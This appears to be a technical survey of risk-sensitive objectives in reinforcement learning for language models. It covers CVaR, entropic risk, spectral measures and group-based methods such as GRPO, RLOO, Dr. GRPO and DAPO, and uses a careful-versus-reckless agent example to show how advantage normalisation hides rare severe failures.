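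With the threshold $\eta$ fixed, the expression is an ordinary average of a transformed return, and the usual policy gradient can maximise it. The learner must also find the threshold, which depends on the policy. Liu and colleagues train a second network to predict it. A poor threshold can reverse the ranking of two policies. At $\eta = 1$, the correct value for the reckless policy, the careful policy scores $1 - 20 \times 0.30 = -5$, which is lower than the reckless one. At $\eta = 0.70$, the careful policy scores 0.70 and the reckless one −3.58. A learner that starts with the reckless policy, fits the threshold to its own returns and then picks the best policy for that threshold will therefore keep the reckless policy.

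### Entropic risk

Entropic risk replaces the tail average with an exponential weighting of all outcomes:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\beta Z)\big].$$

The entropic risk measure, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Z}]$, is risk-averse when $\beta$ is negative and risk-seeking when $\beta$ is positive. When $\beta$ is close to zero, it is approximately $\mathbb{E}[Z] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, which penalizes variance if $\beta$ is negative. Unlike a mean with a variance penalty, it never falls when some outcomes improve and none get worse.

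At $\beta = -1$, the reckless policy's value is

$$-\log\big(0.98\,e^{-1} + 0.02\,e^{10}\big) \approx -\log(0.36 + 440.53) \approx -6.1,$$

against 0.70 for the careful policy. The careful policy has the higher value for every $\beta$ below about −0.055.

Entropic risk requires one exponential moment, $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\beta Z)]$, which a critic can bootstrap exactly when returns are undiscounted. Here, 99.9% of that moment comes from the 2% of episodes that lose data, so a learner that has not seen such an episode has almost no information about the moment's value. The right $\beta$ also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies CVaR by 10 and changes no ranking, but entropic risk keeps its ranking only if the designer also divides $\beta$ by 10.

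### Spectral measures, the worst of k and the best of k

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the tail and none to the rest. Acerbi generalised it to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles:

$$\rho_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

The weights $\phi(u)$ must be non-negative, not increase with $u$, and integrate to 1. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. A weight of $1/\alpha$ up to level $\alpha$ and zero beyond it gives CVaR. VaR doesn't qualify because it puts all its weight on a single level and none on worse ones. Entropic risk doesn't qualify either. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) notes that it is also outside the wider class of distortion measures, which relaxes the condition that worse outcomes get more weight.

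Acerbi proved that such an average is coherent if and only if its weights meet these conditions. For returns, coherence means that improving outcomes never lowers the value, adding a constant to the return adds it to the value, rescaling the return rescales the value, and the value of two returns together is at least the sum of their separate values. VaR violates the last requirement. At level 0.03, one reckless task has a VaR of 1, because data loss has a probability of only 0.02. Two independent reckless tasks lose data at least once with probability 0.0396, so the VaR of their total return is −9, below the sum of their separate VaRs, which is 2. An operator who approved each task by its VaR would underestimate the risk of running both.

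Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. For example, a measure with half its weight on the mean (CVaR at level 1) and half on CVaR at 0.05 gives the reckless policy a value of −1.31. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) extends the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula to all spectral measures by replacing the single threshold with a function. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use a quantile critic to fit that function. They alternate between improving the policy for a fixed function and updating the function from the predicted return distribution at the start of the episode. They prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but a learner can meet that condition without finding the best policy, as the reckless learner stuck at $\eta = 1$ does.

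The expected worst of $k$ independent returns is also a spectral measure. To see this, draw $k$ levels $u_1,\dots,u_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the return $F^{-1}(u_i)$ at each. These are $k$ independent returns from the policy, and the lowest level gives the lowest return. The lowest level exceeds $u$ with probability $(1-u)^k$, so its density is $k(1-u)^{k-1}$ and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)\big] = \int_0^1 k(1-u)^{k-1} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

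The weights are non-negative, decrease with $u$ for $k \geq 2$, and integrate to 1. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) includes the measure as an example under the name MINVAR, which Cherny and Madan gave it in 2009. For the reckless policy it equals $1 - 11(1 - 0.98^k)$, which is 0.56 for $k = 2$, −0.64 for $k = 8$ and −2.66 for $k = 20$. The careful policy already ranks higher at $k = 2$.

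Worst-of-$k$ and CVaR give rare disasters similar weight. CVaR at 0.05 gives the reckless policy's data loss a total weight of 0.40, and the worst of 20 gives it 0.33. But worst-of-$k$ gives some weight to every part of the distribution, so it requires all the quantiles, although the low ones get most of the weight.

Taking the maximum instead of the minimum gives the weights $k u^{k-1}$, which increase with $u$. The expected best of $k$ is therefore risk-seeking, and it equals minus the expected worst of $k$ for the negated returns. The reckless policy's best of two is 0.996, because both attempts lose data in only one of every 2,500 pairs. Best-of-$k$ is a sensible objective if a checker will pick the best of several drafts and discard the others, but it is dangerous if every attempt acts on a live database.

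| Measure | Careful policy | Reckless policy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.78 | First moment |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.70 | 0.54 | Two moments |
| VaR at 0.05 | 0.70 | 1 | One quantile |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 0.70 | −3.4 | All quantiles up to 0.05 |
| Entropic risk at $\beta = -1$ | 0.70 | −6.1 | One exponential moment |
| Worst of 8 | 0.70 | −0.64 | All quantiles, mostly the low ones |
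| Best of 8 | 0.70 | 1.00 | All quantiles, mostly the high ones |

### One prompt or many

These definitions assume a single return distribution, but a training set contains many prompts, each with its own. One can compute the risk measure for each prompt and average the results, or pool the returns of all prompts and apply the measure once. The two methods agree for the mean but can differ greatly for risk measures.

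Suppose a hard prompt always returns 0.1, and an equally frequent easy prompt returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 otherwise. The worst half of the pooled returns comes entirely from the hard prompt, whose return has no spread, so the pooled CVaR at 0.5 is 0.1. Computed separately for each prompt, the CVaR is 0.1 for the hard prompt and $(0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1)/0.5 = 0.84$ for the easy one, for an average of 0.47. If training removed the easy prompt's occasional failures, the average would rise to 0.55 and the pooled value would not change.

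The gap follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. Pooling uses one threshold for all prompts, while the per-prompt version fits a threshold to each, so the pooled CVaR can never be higher than the average of the per-prompt values. The pooled CVaR also depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in twenty were hard, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.76 with the same policy. For this reason, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines tail behaviour jointly by the model, the performance metric and the distribution of prompts. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) plots a Llama 2 model's toxicity scores across all prompts, and they have a long tail. Such a tail in pooled data could come from a few provocative prompts, from occasional bad responses to ordinary ones, or from both.

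Published methods differ on this point, and their descriptions do not always match. Chaudhary and colleagues sample a batch of prompts, generate one completion for each and, after a warm-up period, update the policy only on the completions with the lowest returns. This is pooled risk, which they describe as a way to focus on "hazardous prompts". Liu and colleagues later wrote the same method's objective as an average of per-prompt CVaRs. But one completion per prompt isn't enough to determine whether a low return came from a hard prompt or an unlucky draw.

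Chaudhary and colleagues also evaluated their method on difficult prompts. The task was to continue film reviews positively, and they selected the test prompts with the most negative sentiment. Their method reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, against −1.16 for ordinary training from human feedback. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37. A better average on difficult prompts also doesn't show that the responses to any one prompt became more consistent.

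An operator who wants to know how bad a service's worst responses are should pool responses across the prompts that users really send. A trainer who wants to remove gambles such as the reckless policy needs the per-prompt version, because pooling can hide the gamble among bad results on prompts that are merely hard. However, when per-prompt values are averaged, good results on some prompts can offset terrible ones on others.

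### Would a better reward make the mean sufficient?

A long-standing objection to all of these measures is that if losing data is worse than −10, the designer should give it a lower score, and the mean will then favour the careful policy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this view its foundation in the 1940s by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Risk aversion then comes from a concave utility function, under which a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2022 paper, makes a related case for reinforcement learning. It shows that a suitable reward exists if all goals can be rationally expressed, though it lists risk-sensitive goals among the challenges to that idea.

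For a single prompt, a trainer can optimise entropic risk by changing only the reward. Maximising it at $\beta = -1$ is the same as maximising the average of $-\exp(-Z)$, because the logarithm preserves order, so the trainer can replace each final score $R$ with $-\exp(-R)$. This is harder when rewards arrive at every step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that rewards depending only on the current state and action can't express the standard risk-averse utilities, including the exponential one. This limit mostly doesn't apply to language models, because the prefix records the history. If the prefix determines the rewards so far, the trainer can give the utility of the total as a single reward at the end.

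CVaR violates independence, one of the consistency conditions. Independence requires that if policy A is better than policy B, mixing each with the same third policy in the same proportion leaves A's mixture better. At level 0.05, the careful policy is better than the reckless one, with a CVaR of 0.70 compared with −3.4. Suppose each is mixed with the reckless policy, so that the first mixture acts carefully in one of every fifty episodes and the second is still entirely reckless. The first mixture loses data slightly less often, but its CVaR is slightly worse, at −3.43, because some returns of 0.70 have replaced returns of 1 within the worst 5%. As a result, when a model in training acts carefully in fewer than about 3% of episodes, even an exact CVaR gradient makes it more reckless.

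The case for CVaR is therefore mainly practical. A designer rarely knows how many completed tasks one lost database is worth, and may find it easier to judge how bad the worst 5% of episodes may be. Trainers also often clip rewards to a fixed range to keep updates stable, which can reduce even a correct penalty. If the range is −1 to 1, data loss counts as −1 however large the intended penalty was. The reckless policy's mean then rises to 0.96 and its entropic risk at $\beta = -1$ to 0.88, both above the careful policy's 0.70. The reckless policy's CVaR at 0.05 is 0.20, so the careful policy is still better by that measure.

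This robustness depends on the choice of $\alpha$. If the reckless policy lost data in only 0.1% of episodes, still with a return of −10, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ would be 0.78, again higher than the careful policy's. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it would be −0.10. Liu and colleagues doubt that any one level suits all applications, so they train a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input and lets the operator adjust it after training. To choose $\alpha$, the operator still needs some idea of how rare the failures are.

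## GRPO and related methods: groups in place of a critic

Computing a risk measure requires information about the return distribution. The most widely used training methods for language models have no critic to provide it, so it has to come from the group of $n$ rollouts sampled for the same prompt in one training step.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The paper gives two reasons for dropping PPO's critic. The critic takes extra memory and computation, and it is hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while usually only the last token of a response gets a score. The PPO critic that Chen and colleagues tested was inaccurate, which fits the second reason.

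GRPO takes its baseline from the group. It scores the $n$ responses and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}.$$

Every token in the response gets this advantage. The rest of the update resembles PPO's. It uses the same clipped probability ratios and averages first over the tokens of each response, then over the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

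### Leaving out the response's own return

GRPO's baseline includes the return it is compared with, so it isn't independent of the response. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by averaging only the other returns:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

*Back to Basics* (2024) applied this estimator to language models and credits it to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that leaving out the response's own return keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

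*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a third version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which keeps GRPO's baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantage is $R_i - \bar R$, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows is $\frac{n-1}{n}$ times the RLOO advantage. Including the response's own return in the baseline therefore only multiplies the gradient by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate offsets this. A change in learning rate can't offset the division by $\hat\sigma$, because $\hat\sigma$ differs from group to group.

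Dr. GRPO also drops the averaging over each response's tokens. With that averaging, each token of a failed 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 1,000-token response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the change on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly, while Dr. GRPO made incorrect responses substantially shorter without hurting accuracy.

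### Which versions developers use

Developers of recent open models disagree on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports training that largely followed an asynchronous form of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) both report training without this division.

Another common change is to discard groups in which every rollout has the same return, because their advantages are all zero and they contribute nothing to the update. DAPO, a variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. It still divides by the standard deviation, as the formulas in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) show. *Olmo 3* describes a similar filter, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) used DAPO's sampling method to keep batches full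 when training a model to write olympiad proofs. How often a prompt gives a usable group depends on its difficulty. With groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted an average of 5.26 usable steps per training run for easy prompts and 2.14 for prompts that the model seemed unable to learn.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, distinguish the three methods by how they use the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Other variants mainly change how the update handles the ratio of new to old probabilities. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compared four methods in a project that trained a trillion-parameter model. CISPO improved the reward fastest and was the least stable, followed on both counts by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO, which computes one ratio for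 the whole response, kept the policy's outputs varied but gave it little incentive to reason at greater length. None of these choices changes what can be learned about risk from the group.

### What a group records

The returns in a group form an empirical return distribution. In a group of eight, each return has a probability of 1/8. Sorted from lowest to highest, the returns roughly estimate the quantiles that a distributional critic such as QR-DQN would learn. RLOO and Dr. GRPO use only the mean of this distribution. GRPO also uses the standard deviation, but only to rescale the advantages within the group, so it doesn't penalise variance.

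The group also provides an estimate of returns only from the prompt onwards. Suppose an agent takes nine harmless turns and deletes a database in the tenth. A good critic's prediction would drop at the tenth turn, which would locate the mistake, whereas GRPO penalises all ten turns equally. More rollouts from the same prompt would improve the estimate at the prompt but wouldn't give one at the tenth turn. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each reasoning step and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, but it needs a second model for the scoring.

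In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) argue that this uniform credit causes a growing bias when individual turns have their own rewards, because the group mean estimates the value of the prompt and not of the current turn. This is an error in each turn's advantage, but it doesn't bias the gradient, because a baseline that depends only on the prompt cancels on average, and so do rewards that arrived before the turn. It does add noise to the gradient, which can be considerable over a long episode.

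Mishra and colleagues also find that the learning signal is sparse. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the variance of an advantage is $\frac{n-1}{n}$ times the variance of the return, where $n$ is the group size. Once the policy gives nearly the same result every time, most rollouts therefore contribute almost nothing. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using groups of 2, 4 and 8 rollouts and three random seeds. Every 50 steps they stacked the rollouts' gradient contributions into a matrix and computed its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it contains. The effective rank stayed near 2 for every group size, although a group of eight could have had seven independent directions.

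Mishra and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that advantages in a group sum to zero. But that constraint removes only one direction, so most of the effect probably comes from their other proposed cause, that responses to the same prompt have similar gradients. Training still progressed faster with larger groups in their experiment, so extra rollouts are useful, but the new information grows more slowly than the number of rollouts.

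### How normalisation erases severity

The reckless policy returns 1 with probability 0.98 and −10 when it loses data. In about 85% of groups of eight rollouts, all eight return 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages would also be zero if all eight lost data. If exactly one rollout loses data, the mean return is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 3.64, so GRPO gives the failed rollout an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38.

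These advantages would be the same if the return for losing data were −1,000. Suppose seven rollouts have the same return and the failed rollout's return is lower by $D$. The failed rollout is then $7D/8$ below the mean, and the others are $D/8$ above it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{7}\,D/8$, cancels $D$ and gives advantages of $-\sqrt{7}$ and $1/\sqrt{7}$.

| Other seven returns | Remaining return | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
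|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 for all | 0 for all | 0 for all |
| 1 | 0.99 | −2.65 and +0.38 | −0.009 and +0.001 | −0.010 and +0.001 |
| 1 | −10 | −2.65 and +0.38 | −9.63 and +1.38 | −11 and +1.57 |
| 1 | −1,000 | −2.65 and +0.38 | −875.9 and +125.1 | −1,001 and +143 |

GRPO therefore treats a trivial flaw and a destroyed database the same way. The same cancellation occurs in every group with two distinct returns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference between the returns remains. In groups with more distinct returns, the advantages keep some information about the gaps between returns, but no advantage in a group of $n$ can fall below $-\sqrt{n-1}$, which is −2.65 for eight rollouts.

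This can even reverse the direction of training. Suppose the model acts recklessly half the time and a rollout that loses data returns −1,000. The reckless policy's mean return is −19.02, far below the careful policy's 0.70, but about 92% of groups contain no data loss. In a typical such group, four careful rollouts return 0.70 and four reckless ones return 1. GRPO gives each careful rollout an advantage of −1 and each reckless one +1, so the reckless rollouts' advantages add up to +4.

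About 7% of groups contain one data loss. If the other seven rollouts are four careful ones and three reckless successes, all seven get about +0.38, so the reckless total is −2.65 + 3 × 0.38 = −1.5. A total of −1.5 in so few groups can't outweigh +4 in nearly every other group, so GRPO makes the model more reckless. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the reckless total is about −500 in a group with a data loss and +0.6 in the others, and training moves towards the careful policy. A harsher penalty for lost data wouldn't help GRPO, because the failed rollout's advantage can't fall below −2.65.

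Advantages in RLOO and Dr. GRPO still reflect how severe a failure is, but the updates are very noisy. In the last row of the table, RLOO gives each of the seven successful rollouts an advantage of +143, including any that succeeded by luck. Trainers usually limit such updates. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, for example, reports capping the length of the gradient at 1. Capping the gradient of the whole batch preserves the relative weight of the groups in it, but prevents a step that contains a disaster from counting for much more than any other step. The penalties in that project's tool-use tasks were also much milder than −10. An agent that met every requirement but caused an unrequested side effect got a reward of 0.

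The same loss of information affects tasks with several rewards. In a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so meeting two goals gives no larger advantage than meeting one. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them up.

### Overconfidence about random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a similar failure when training models to predict probabilities. The model states the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Stating the true probability maximises the expected reward.

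Their first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model chose one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. With GRPO, it learned to answer 0.01 when the true rate was below one half and 0.99 when the rate was above one half. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a given measurement in cells, using results from real CRISPR experiments and four rollouts per question. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

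| Method | Synthetic data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, so counting only correct yes-or-no answers would not have revealed the problem. In the synthetic experiment, changing how strongly the update clipped probability ratios made almost no difference, so the division is the likely cause.

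For example, suppose the true probability is 0.8, and half the rollouts in a group say 0.8 while the other half say 0.99. Scored against the same outcome, 0.99 earns slightly more than 0.8 if the event happens and far less if it doesn't (−4.6 against −1.6). GRPO gives 0.99 an advantage of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the average is −0.21, which correctly favours the honest forecast of 0.8. As with lost data, the average advantage under GRPO depends on how often an answer beats the others in its group, but not on by how much.

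Bereket and Leskovec propose removing the division, and their results support this for any task where rare outcomes carry large penalties. They don't establish whether it should also be removed for mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

### Why some trainers still normalise

With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. Severity isn't an issue because all failures count the same. The division does give more weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which changes the objective GRPO optimises. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the versions on a model with about a billion parameters. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, so its average lead was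 no larger than the difference between its two runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has practical benefits. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. In the tool-calling experiments of *GDPO*, removing the division from GRPO barely changed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, which went from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76% to 0%. However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division amplifies gradient noise most on prompts whose rewards hardly vary.

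One compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes as the more typical practice in reinforcement learning. This keeps the overall scale of updates stable, while a group containing a disastrous response still affects the update more than a group with a trivial flaw.

### Bias in groups with mixed results

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that remains even without the division. They consider right-or-wrong rewards and only groups with both successes and failures, since the others produce no update. The average success rate in these groups is higher than the prompt's true rate for hard prompts and lower for easy ones. For example, if a prompt's true success rate is 0.10, about 57% of groups of eight are mixed, and their average success rate is 0.176.

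The baseline is therefore too high on average for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. Yang and colleagues prove that, as a result, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit on average and incorrect answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. With groups of up to eight and a true success rate below 0.125, the average of every group that contains both correct and incorrect answers is above the true rate, because even one success in eight gives an average of 0.125.

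The paper's title overstates the problem, however, because the error vanishes when one averages over all groups, including those with no update, as Yang and colleagues note. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the corresponding result for the gradient. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the expected gradient estimate is $\frac{n-1}{n}$ times the true gradient for every success rate. Discarding uniform groups and drawing new prompts at random doesn't change the expected direction either, because the average gradient over a prompt's mixed groups is too large by exactly enough to make up for the discarded ones.

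Yang and colleagues correct the advantages with HA-DW, which keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate and compares each group with it. On prompts that are harder than usual, it gives more weight to correct responses and less to incorrect ones, and on easier prompts it does the opposite. Added to GRPO, it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 in place of the running estimate, the smaller model scored 47.8. Since the expected gradient already pointed in the right direction, the gains probably come from the greater emphasis on hard prompts rather than from removing a bias.

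*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) also shifts the emphasis towards hard prompts, but by multiplying every advantage in a group by $(1 - \hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the group's success rate. This is meant to stop training from concentrating on common solutions at the expense of rare correct ones. With groups of eight, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

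HA-DW and F-GRPO have opposite effects on a rare failure. Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed and the running success rate is 0.5. Apart from a common scaling factor, HA-DW multiplies the failed rollout's advantage by 1.45 and the successful rollouts' advantages by 0.69. At $\gamma = 1$, F-GRPO multiplies all eight advantages by 0.125. A developer who adopts F-GRPO to preserve rare successes also loses most of the signal from a rare disaster on an otherwise easy task.

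## Binary rewards reduce the return distribution to a success rate

Much of the work on GRPO and its variants uses verifiable rewards of 0 or 1. The return distribution for a prompt then has only one unknown, the success rate $p$. In risk-sensitive training, a risk measure therefore depends on that distribution only through $p$.

### Why risk measures can't contradict the mean on one prompt

On a given prompt, a binary return is 1 with probability $p$, the policy's success rate, and 0 with probability $1-p$. Two policies with the same success rate on that prompt therefore have the same return distribution, however different their responses are.

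The usual risk measures depend only on the return distribution. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) calls such measures law-invariant and gives the mean, CVaR and entropic risk as examples. For a 0/1 return, any law-invariant measure is therefore a function $g(p)$ of the success rate $p$.

Most of these measures are also monotone. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (2026) states the condition in terms of stochastic order: if one return is at least as likely as another to exceed any given threshold, the measure must assign it at least as high a value. With returns of 0 and 1, the policy with the higher success rate meets this condition, so $g(p)$ never falls as $p$ rises. On a single prompt, a monotone measure can assign equal values to two policies with different means, but it can't rank them in the opposite order from their means.

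A variance penalty can reverse the ranking of policies by success rate, because the penalized value doesn't always increase with the success rate $p$. With a penalty of twice the variance, the value is $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is 0 for a policy that always fails and −0.08 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. Training with this penalty would push the second policy towards never succeeding.

The quantile function of a 0/1 return is 0 up to level $1-p$ and 1 above it, which gives simple closed forms.

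| Measure | As a function of $p$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $p$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| VaR at 0.05 | 1 if $p>0.95$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | $\max(0,\ 1-(1-p)/0.05)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Entropic risk at $\beta=-2$ | $-\tfrac12\log(1-p+pe^{-2})$ | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Worst of 8 | $p^8$ | 0.004 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Best of 8 | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

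CVaR at 0.05 is the most awkward of these to train with. Unless $p$ exceeds 0.95, the worst 5% of outcomes are all failures and the CVaR is 0. Raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore doesn't change the objective, and its exact gradient is zero throughout that range.

A distributional critic adds no information either. When the return is always 0 or 1, its mean at any prefix determines its whole distribution, and an ordinary critic already predicts that mean.

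### Risk aversion favours easy prompts

The choice of measure does matter once training covers many prompts. If the trainer averages $g(p)$ over prompts, each prompt contributes the gradient

$$\nabla g(p) = g'(p)\,\nabla p.$$

For a 0/1 reward, the ordinary policy gradient is $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success rate. A risk measure $g(p)$ multiplies each prompt's gradient by a weight, $g'(p)$, without changing its direction.

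For a spectral measure with weights $\phi(u)$ on the quantiles, $g(p)$ is the integral of $\phi$ from $1-p$ to 1, so the prompt's weight is $\phi(1-p)$. Because $\phi(u)$ never increases with $u$, the prompt's weight never decreases with $p$, and every spectral measure gives its largest weights to the prompts that the model already solves most reliably. Worst-of-8 gives a weight of 0.06 at $p=0.5$ and 6.9 at $p=0.98$. Entropic risk at $\beta=-2$ isn't spectral, but its weight also increases with $p$, from 0.76 to 2.83 at the same two values of $p$.

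CVaR favors prompts that the model usually solves because, on a prompt it usually fails, failure is the normal outcome and success is the rare one. Suppose a model can either solve one problem always and another never, or solve each half the time. The mean success rate is 0.5 both ways, but the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.5 for the first option and 0 for the second. An operator who can hand the unsolved task to a person may well prefer the first option. Someone who wants a model to learn new mathematics probably wouldn't, and should find a risk-seeking objective more useful, such as best-of-$k$ (usually called pass@$k$), whose weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is largest on hard prompts.

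### The objective behind each training rule

Trainers choose a formula for the advantage, and that formula implies a function of $p$ that they rarely choose on purpose. Davis and Recht (2025) worked out this function in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

Their result covers any rule that sets the advantage of a response from its own result and from $s$, the number of correct responses among the other $n-1$. Let a correct response get the advantage $b_s$ and an incorrect one $a_s$. For a fixed $s$, the other responses are independent of this one, so $a_s$ acts as a baseline and cancels on average. What remains is $(b_s - a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$, which has a binomial distribution, gives an expected update of $h_n'(p)\,\nabla p$ with

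$$h_n'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{n-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-1-s}.$$

On average, therefore, every such rule performs gradient ascent on some function $h_n(p)$. The gap $b_s - a_s$ is always 1 for RLOO and $(n-1)/n$ for Dr. GRPO, so both perform gradient ascent on the mean reward, $p$.

Rejection sampling gives something different. It discards the incorrect responses and averages the gradients of the correct ones, so $a_s = 0$ and $b_s = n/(s+1)$. The sum then simplifies to

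$$h_n'(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p},$$

which approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$, as the group grows. For GRPO, Davis and Recht replace the group's mean and standard deviation by their true values. The weight becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

The size of the actual update also depends on the size of $\nabla p$. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that GRPO's gradient for a prompt is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses. This agrees with Davis and Recht's result, because $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the same difference. The table multiplies each weight by $p(1-p)$.

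| Rule or objective | Function of $p$ | Weight | Update size at $p=0.02$ | At $0.5$ | At $0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (Dr. GRPO up to a constant) | $p$ | $1$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Rejection sampling, large groups | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| GRPO divided by the variance, large groups | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
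| CVaR at 0.05 | see above | 20 if $p>0.95$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Entropic risk at $\beta=-2$ | see above | $0.43/(1-0.86p)$ | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The last three columns explain an apparent disagreement in the literature. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) and similar analyses say that group methods concentrate on prompts of medium difficulty, while others criticise GRPO for emphasising very easy and very hard prompts. *FADE* includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, and the critics omit it. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also includes it. Two of the weightings it proposes for hard prompts have update sizes of $1-p$ and 1, which match the rows for the logarithm and the log-odds.

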